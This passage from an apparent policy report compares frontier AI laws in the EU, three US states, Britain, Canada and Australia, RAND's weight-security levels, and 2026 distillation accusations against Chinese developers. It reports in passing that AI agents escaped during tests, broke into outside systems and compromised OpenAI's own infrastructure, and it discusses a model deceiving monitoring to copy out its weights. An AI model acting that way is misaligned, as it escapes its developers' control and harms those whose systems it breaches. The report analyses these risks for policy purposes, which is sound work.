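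The Commission sent both companies further questions in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers call on the EU to independently check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The Korean company's notification would be one such declaration.

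In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or withdrawn a model under these rules so far.

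The EU may hesitate to force the withdrawal of an American model. President Trump has accused it of using its technology laws against American companies. Withdrawing a closed model would also cut off European businesses, some of which complained when they lost access to Anthropic's models in June. A fine or a binding promise of better security would be easier to defend at home.

### Copies, foreign developers and internal use

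A recall order can apply to the provider but not to the thousands of people who may have downloaded the weights. Some of them will alter the model, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider under the act only in exceptional cases. Under the Commission's guidelines, the usual test is whether the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. For the Korean model, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and removing the model's refusals would take a tiny fraction of it. Someone who removed them and uploaded the result would have none of the duties in Article 55, although other laws might apply.

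The rule is reasonable for the many companies that fine-tune a model for their own customers, since few of them could afford a full risk assessment. But it means the original developer has to anticipate what other people will do with the weights.

Article 54, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative there before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. Open-source developers are exempt unless their model has systemic risk. The representative gives the Commission an address and a source of documents, but no assets from which to collect a fine. If the Korean company sells nothing in the EU, the Commission would struggle to collect one, because foreign courts generally do not enforce another government's penalties. The company would also lose little if it were excluded from the market.

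The company could also state clearly that it does not offer the model in Europe. Under the guidelines, a European business that built the model into a product anyway would then take on the provider's duties, which gives the Commission a business within its reach to hold responsible. This rule does little about a private user who ignores the statement and downloads the file.

It is less settled whether the act applies to models used only inside a company. The act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and a company that never markets a model does not fit the ordinary definition of a provider. But the act's preamble says that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes this to mean that the exception for purely internal use does not extend to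 them. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty on its own.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines arguments for and against applying the act to models that companies use only internally. One argument for coverage is that the exclusion applies only before deployment, so it ends when a company puts a model into use for its own staff. The act may also apply when a system runs abroad but people in the EU use its output. The opposing arguments rely partly on a separate exception for scientific research, which an AI company could claim for a model it uses only to develop better models.

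The summer's break-ins happened during tests, which makes the Commission's case harder. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the act covers them at all. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is most convincing for a model already on sale in Europe, since its provider undoubtedly has duties under Article 55, which extend to risks from development. It is weakest for a model that no customer has ever used, although a thief could steal its weights just as well.

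## American state laws, and the approach of Britain, Canada and Australia

Three American states have passed laws that clearly apply to models a company uses only internally, which the EU's act may not cover. California's SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first frontier AI safety law in the country, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. These laws mainly require developers to prepare for dangerous models and to disclose how. Britain, Canada and Australia appear to have no comparable statute.

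### Developers, frameworks and weights

The three laws share most of their wording. The California text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. It is unclear from Epoch AI's estimate whether Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025, would have met it.

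Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models fall outside the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model would probably fall outside all three laws, because removing them takes far less than 10^26 FLOP.

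A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it uses and how it responds to incidents. The laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in a specified way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

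Every frontier developer has to publish a short report on a new model's intended uses and restrictions when it launches the model. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They can black out trade secrets and security details.

According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes previously voluntary promises enforceable and also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

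The laws take the same approach to security. The framework must describe how the developer keeps insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights", but the laws set no minimum level of protection. They also do not define "unreleased". The term most naturally includes the weights of a closed model that is already on sale, since customers never receive them.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, here in the version the Illinois Senate passed, use the same definitions as California. The main differences are these:

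| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
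| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### A theft of unreleased weights

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco, with offices in New York and Chicago, discovers on 1 March 2027 that an intruder has copied the weights of an unreleased model. Nobody has been hurt, so none of the three laws requires the company to report the theft yet. They count stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury".

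The company does have to follow the response plan in its own framework, at least in California and New York, where the framework duty already applies. It must not make misleading public statements about how well it is managing the risk. If an employee responsible for such risks reasonably believes the theft endangers the public and tells the attorney general, California and Illinois forbid the company to retaliate. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

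Suppose the thieves use the model to attack a hospital's network on 10 March and a patient dies. The company establishes the connection on Friday 12 March. It must report to New York and Illinois by Monday 15 March, and to California by 27 March. If it finds that the attack is continuing and more patients are in immediate danger, it must tell the police or another suitable authority by Saturday 13 March.

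The company may never make that connection, since it cannot see what happens on the thieves' computers. Under the EU's code of practice, a signatory would normally have to report the theft itself within five days, so EU officials could learn of it by 6 March without officials in California, the company's home state, being told.

Legislators may have wanted to avoid a flood of reports about minor intrusions, since the same clause covers any unauthorised access to the weights. A rule limited to the copying of weights would also have prevented this. New York could still narrow the gap, because the RAISE Act lets its new enforcement office consider additional reporting requirements.

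A theft is reportable before anyone is hurt only if the model itself deceived the developer's monitoring to copy its weights out, and this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The company would then have to report the deception, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke it.

### Releases and internal use

None of these laws lets an official stop a release because the model is dangerous. A developer can release a model at the same time as it publishes the risk assessment, even if the assessment is alarming. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model there without a current registration, but to register, the developer only has to provide details such as names, addresses, owners and contacts, and pay a share of the agency's costs. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day.

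The release might violate the company's own framework, if the framework says that the company will not launch a model above a certain level of risk. However, the company can change its framework first and has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, by which time the model could be on sale. A $1 million fine is also at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if they determined it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025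 after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text omits the ban on dangerous releases and reduces the fines to a tenth of the original amounts.

The laws cover internal use much better. They apply from the start of training, and the framework must address the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so they help officials more than the public.

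California, the only state whose law was then in force, may not have required OpenAI and Anthropic to report the break-ins by their agents in summer 2026. Nobody is known to have been injured, so unless the damage was catastrophic, the companies would have had to report only if the agents had deceived their own developers in the way the law describes.

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on the result, and must see the unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions. The audit checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

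CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Two other California bills also dealt with outside checks. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers on request, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Neither version required developers to pass an audit before releasing a model.

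### The bill California vetoed

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train, and some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against sophisticated attackers and be able to shut down every copy under its control. The bill also required annual outside audits and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

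SB 1047 would have applied differently to the theft of 1 March, because it would have required developers to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of such harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had opposed it, and open-weight developers feared liability for what others did with their models.

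Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* describes how the group's principle of "trust but verify" led to the disclosure duties in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. His objection to regulating by size applies equally to SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The bigger change was in what the state could demand of developers above the threshold, which probably made the bill easier for both the industry and the governor to accept.

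### The dispute over a national law

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws, and it has come close to doing so for AI several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

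The following month, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled. The three frontier laws therefore stand for now.

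The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It uses the same 10^26 threshold as the states. Developers' duties under the bill vary with their size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

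As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

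On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would set a national minimum and leave stricter state laws in place. The bill would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

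The technology industry wants a single national rule so that companies do not have to follow fifty different ones. One trade group, the CCIA, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Using its own assumptions, it estimated that overriding such laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. The argument is weaker for frontier developers than for the industry as a whole, because very few of those laws concern frontier models, and a company can satisfy all three of the states that regulate them by meeting the shortest deadlines and hiring an auditor. All three also let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal law, once the state has designated one.

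Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when they take control in January. Bills from the current Congress lapse then. A new FRONTIER Act would still need Republican support, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Some groups want more than disclosure, including Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, which has called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Neither the state laws nor Trahan's bill is known to include that power.

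Congress may act sooner on chips, through the annual defence bill, which it hopes to pass by the end of 2026. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, as of 23 November senators were considering an amendment that would stop exports of certain top-end chips to China and some other countries, but the House had passed its version without such a ban. Legislators were also circulating a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which would stop Chinese customers from buying top-end chips or using them remotely, with no end date. The act would give the restriction on rented computing power a firmer legal basis than the November rule does.

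The Nvidia affair has strengthened the case for these provisions in Congress. After pressure from Trump, Nvidia reinstated its chief executive 11 days after he resigned. The Commerce Department finally put Megaspeed on the Entity List the same day. The leaders of both parties in the House have backed adding chip restrictions to the bill, but Congress had not agreed on a final text by early December.

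### Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain has no frontier AI statute. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the plan in its first legislative programme but has not turned it into law. The AI Security Institute still tests models by agreement. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

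Some general British laws affect proliferation. Breaking into a developer's computers to copy weights is a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers stop a foreign buyer from taking over an AI company or acquiring some of its assets, which could include its weights. But neither act requires a developer to test a model before release or publish a safety plan.

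Canada came closer to passing a statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. The government later proposed adding duties for general-purpose systems, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. The next government emphasized business use of AI more, and it appears not to have replaced the bill. Canada has a 2023 voluntary code for advanced generative AI and a safety institute, founded in 2024, that studies the risks but has no power over model releases.

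Australia made a similar change. In September 2024 its government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, including general-purpose models. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose instead to rely on existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and privacy, and promised a new AI safety institute. Those laws can help people harmed by a product, but they do little to keep a model's weights from spreading.

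### Whether to wait

The three governments have sensible reasons to wait. Nearly all the models concerned come from American companies, and California already requires those companies to publish their frameworks, which the three governments can read. A small market that adds its own rules may get new models later or not at all. Testing methods are also changing quickly, and a statute is hard to correct. Fiefia calls the American states "laboratories of democracy", and foreign governments can also learn from these states' laws. By 2029, for example, they will be able to see whether the first Illinois audits found anything useful.

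Waiting to legislate also protects the British institute's good working relationship with developers, who voluntarily give it early access to their models. A company facing fines might share only what the law requires. That worry is plausible, but a law could require a minimum and leave the voluntary testing in place.

The first argument against waiting is that foreign governments cannot read the incident reports and summaries on internal use that companies send to state agencies. These are confidential, and California's law names other American authorities as possible recipients but no foreign ones. If someone stole model weights in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the British government would depend on the company to tell it, unless another law required a report. Companies are also least reliable about sharing information voluntarily when it reflects badly on them.

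Legislation is also slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect about eighteen months later. Illinois gives developers about as long between the governor's signature and their first audits. A government that starts drafting only after a serious incident would probably need longer, because it also has to get the bill through Parliament.

The case for waiting is strongest for compute thresholds and detailed testing rules, which may soon be outdated. It is much weaker for a short law requiring developers to secure their models' weights and report a theft within days. Such a law would place little extra burden on companies, since those that signed the EU's code have already promised to do both.

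## Protecting models against theft and imitation

A law requiring developers to secure their weights would have to specify which attackers they must keep out, because stopping a foreign intelligence agency requires very different defences from stopping an amateur with a stolen password. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024), from the American research institute RAND, proposed a scale of five security levels (SL), each defined by the attacker it would probably stop. Developers and other researchers have since borrowed this scale.

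### The five levels

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources | Typical protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Prompt software updates, sensible passwords |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Good corporate security: two-step login, monitoring, encrypted storage |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, staff vetting, outside attempts to break in |
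| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million | Isolated and guarded systems, strict limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion | Purpose-built hardware, near-total isolation, checks on suppliers, government help |

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 also needs the protections of the levels below. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, and a thief needs only one to succeed.

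Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. If a developer let no more than 1 megabit per second leave its secure network, copying the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights would take about 130 days, compared with 19 minutes over a fast link. But a popular service could not operate under that limit. One that sends 1,000 answers a second at 5 kilobytes each needs 40 megabits per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would copy the weights in just over three days. The developer therefore has to check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume.

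Know-how is much harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to training methods and design knowledge, and notes that people can pass some of this knowledge on in a brief conversation. It is most useful to a rival that already has the chips to train its own model.

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require government help. The requirements are still being worked out. The first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, has published a proposal for a national "sprint" towards that level.

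### What developers say about their own security

No leading developer appears to have published an independently confirmed RAND security level. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says the companies' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere", so outsiders can only estimate them.

Some developers have described their security goals. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data. The controls were meant to stop sophisticated attackers outside government. That is close to SL3, except that SL3 is also meant to stop sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale directly, recommending SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction and SL4 for one that could largely automate AI research. Neither statement is a claim that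 the company could stop a determined state.

The incidents of 2026 give some reason for doubt. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) cites a statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody has reported that weights were at risk. Still, RAND's scale ranks human attackers, and few companies had planned for an insider threat from a capable model running inside their own network.

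### How a model learns from another model's answers

A rival that cannot steal a model can instead try distillation, in which one model learns from a stronger one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls the stronger model the "teacher" and the other the "student".

Suppose a developer wants its student model to program better. It sends the teacher 100,000 programming tasks, runs the code that comes back and keeps the answers that work. It then trains the student on those answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a task x and an answer consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum:

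−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, given the task and the tokens so far. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same answer. After enough examples, the student also gets better at similar tasks outside the data.

The teacher model's reasoning is more valuable than its final answers because a student model trained on each step can learn the method. Developers therefore often hide the full reasoning, and rivals look for ways to extract it. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the student's developer can use the grades in further training. The student's developer can target particular skills by choosing which questions to ask (CNAS, 2026).

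But the student does not receive the teacher's weights or design, and it is unlikely to pick up abilities that the questions never drew out, whereas a thief with the weights has the whole model. The student also has to be fairly capable already, so its developer still needs its own chips and data.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China in a letter that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter's description of intermediaries that helped Chinese companies get around OpenAI's restrictions.

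In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies had used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant for copying Claude with those of ordinary customers.

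A second Anthropic report, on 10 September, named seven companies. It repeated the accusations against the first three and added Alibaba, Z.AI (also called Zhipu), Xiaomi and SenseTime, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The main figures from the two reports are:

| Report | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given |
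| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Z.AI | Over 3.4 million | June to July |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June of extracting Claude's responses, counting 28 million exchanges, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that this campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. The two Alibaba figures therefore overlap, and adding them would count some exchanges twice.

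These quantities of data are small compared with those used in a full training run, but they are cheap for what they offer. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 150 billion, or about 1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable, Anthropic's most expensive public model. At that price the answers would cost about $7.5 million, but the actual cost would be lower because Alibaba was mostly copying cheaper models.

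The traffic was also hard to spot from any single account. Alibaba's more than 3,500 accounts peaked at almost three million exchanges a day. That is about 850 per account, which a programmer with a busy coding agent might reach. The accounts were detectable because they sent the same instruction, designed to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic's evidence that Chinese developers were behind the accounts looks fairly strong. The company says that technical details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. But Anthropic holds the records, competes with the companies it accuses and favours export controls on China. No independent researcher appears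 to have checked its figures.

The US government supports the accusations. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses six Chinese companies of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness, and calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

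The details of the advisory are less convincing. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but both came out more than six months after R1, so they could only have helped with later versions of V3. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence. The advisory also says Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 was available for only about a month before Moonshot published K3's weights. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but hardly for most of it.

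The number of exchanges also doesn't reliably show how much a company learned. According to Infobae, Moonshot passed about 300,000 of its customers' questions to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. It could have saved those answers for training, but it may have only wanted to give its customers better answers.

Reuters found more direct evidence that copying matters. It reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Z.AI had missed a November release date for its next large model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. The source was one unnamed person, and large models are often late for other reasons. Z.AI released a smaller model that month, which it said performed as well as models three or four times its size. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*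 notes that some experts doubt distillation alone can explain how fast Chinese models have improved.

Moonshot has issued a denial, according to The Business Times. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China's government has rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese companies. It also mentions a claim that an American developer, Thinking Machines, used a Kimi model to generate early training data. Moonshot had published that model's weights, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts, but the example shows how ordinary the technique is. Many writers and publishers also accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of training on their work without permission, which makes it awkward for the two companies to complain about copying.

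### The law on stolen weights and copied answers

Breaking into a developer's network to copy a model's weights is a crime in the United States, the EU and Britain. If the weights are a trade secret, the developer can also sue for damages, and in the United States the thief can go to prison. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking documents about the company's AI chips and data centres. These laws can deter a developer's employees but have little effect on intelligence officers abroad.

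Either kind of law is harder to apply to distillation. American trade-secret law forbids "improper means" but expressly permits reverse engineering, and a company that sells answers to the public can hardly claim that those answers are secret. Its best argument is that the buyers lied about who they were, because misrepresentation counts as improper. The argument is stronger for model reasoning that developers try to hide than for ordinary answers.

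The main American hacking law punishes access without authorisation. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted it narrowly, which makes it difficult to treat a breach of a website's terms as a crime. A developer has a better case against someone who returns under a false name after being banned.

Contract law is simpler, because the leading American developers' terms of service forbid customers to use the models' answers to build competing models. But a contract binds only the people who accept it, and Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying records of other people's conversations with American models. The American developer might sue the customer who sold the records, but the buyer never agreed to its terms. Even if an American developer won against a Chinese company, it would struggle to collect damages unless that company had assets outside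 China, as Alibaba does.

The US government could put the companies on the Entity List. Applications to supply a listed company usually face a presumption of denial (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June 2026 officials from several agencies had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

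A listing might not have stopped the copying. The United States put SenseTime on its Entity List in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, and Anthropic still accused both of distillation in 2026. The list restricts exports, and it is doubtful that answering a question through an API counts as one. A listing can still make distillation less useful by denying the company the chips it needs to train on the answers.

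### American proposals against distillation

The White House promised a crackdown in April 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). In July its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, and the treasury secretary announced an investigation that could lead to sanctions. By early December, no sanctions or prosecutions specifically for distillation appear to have followed.

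The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in Congress, would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models. Officials would then consider putting them on the Entity List or imposing financial sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The bill was due before a House committee in April, and in mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it. Lau and colleagues do not list it among the candidates for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

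The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, is milder. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the bill would have NIST, the standards agency, work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance on preventing them. A definition would be useful because developers also use distillation legitimately on their own models. Both bills lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

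For now, the companies mostly protect their models themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about suspected copying, and in June OpenAI suspended API users linked to Alibaba. The September advisory recommends closer monitoring and stronger identity checks. It also suggests that developers subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training.

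### Why no law sets a minimum level

No law in the United States, the EU, Britain, Canada or Australia appears to set a specific minimum security level for model weights. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" protection for the most capable models, and the American state laws require large developers to describe their protections. The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers cloud companies and data centres but requires only measures "appropriate" to the risk. The deleted AI Diffusion Rule came closest, but its security guidelines applied only to some exported weights, not to those American developers kept in the United States. Trade-secret law also sets no fixed standard, but it gives developers an incentive to protect their weights, because they lose their claim if they did not take reasonable steps to keep them secret.

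Legislators would struggle to write RAND's security levels into law. An inspector can confirm that a company encrypts its weights, but nobody can prove that the company would withstand a thousand state hackers working for years. A law could list specific measures instead, but the list would soon be outdated and companies might do nothing beyond it. Requiring SL5 would also be unfair to developers if they need help from intelligence agencies and the government has not offered it.

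Those difficulties mostly concern the highest security levels. The protections at SL3 are well understood, and an auditor could check most of them, including how many copies of the weights exist and who can access them. A law could require SL3 protections from any developer whose model is more capable than the best open-weight model, and leave the higher levels to guidance until the standards mature.

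### Who bears the cost of protection

Protection against theft mainly burdens the developer. Researchers work more slowly if they need a colleague's approval to access a model's weights, and a small company may not be able to afford separate guarded systems. But most small companies have models weaker than those anyone can download, so a thief would gain little from them. A start-up that does reach the frontier may have to rent secure computing from a larger competitor.

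Measures against distillation place more of the burden on customers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because copiers had exploited these most often. Many outsiders also use these accounts to study its models. A university team testing Claude may send tens of thousands of similar questions about one skill, much like the pattern Anthropic associates with distillation. If the company mistook the team for a copier and quietly altered Claude's answers, as the advisory suggests, the team could publish wrong results without knowing it. Developers could reduce this risk by registering researchers in advance, but each company would then decide who may study its models.

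Checks on nationality have other problems. In March Anthropic began secretly looking for signs of Chinese users, such as their time zones, and withdrew the system after a researcher discovered it, according to Xataka. A time zone is weak evidence of whom someone works for, and millions of people in Singapore and Malaysia share China's. Checking who owns a customer is more precise, but AI companies disagree about whom to exclude. Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned companies wherever they are. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a report that OpenAI and Google had served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which was legal. A copier turned away by one developer can therefore try another. A common rule on identity checks would prevent this, though resellers with false documents would still get some customers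 through.

Weak protection can undo much stricter measures elsewhere. The restrictions on Mythos 5, for example, would not have stopped someone who already had a copy of its weights. Distillation does less damage than theft, because the copy is partial and takes chips and time to make. Governments therefore have a reason to require strong security for the weights first, and to reserve the most intrusive identity checks for customers who want large volumes of answers or the most dangerous capabilities.

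## Models whose weights anyone can download

Security standards protect only the weights that a developer wants to keep private. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, anyone could download them, including people whom Western companies would have refused as customers. The weights came with a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but a licence does little to stop someone who intends to break the law.

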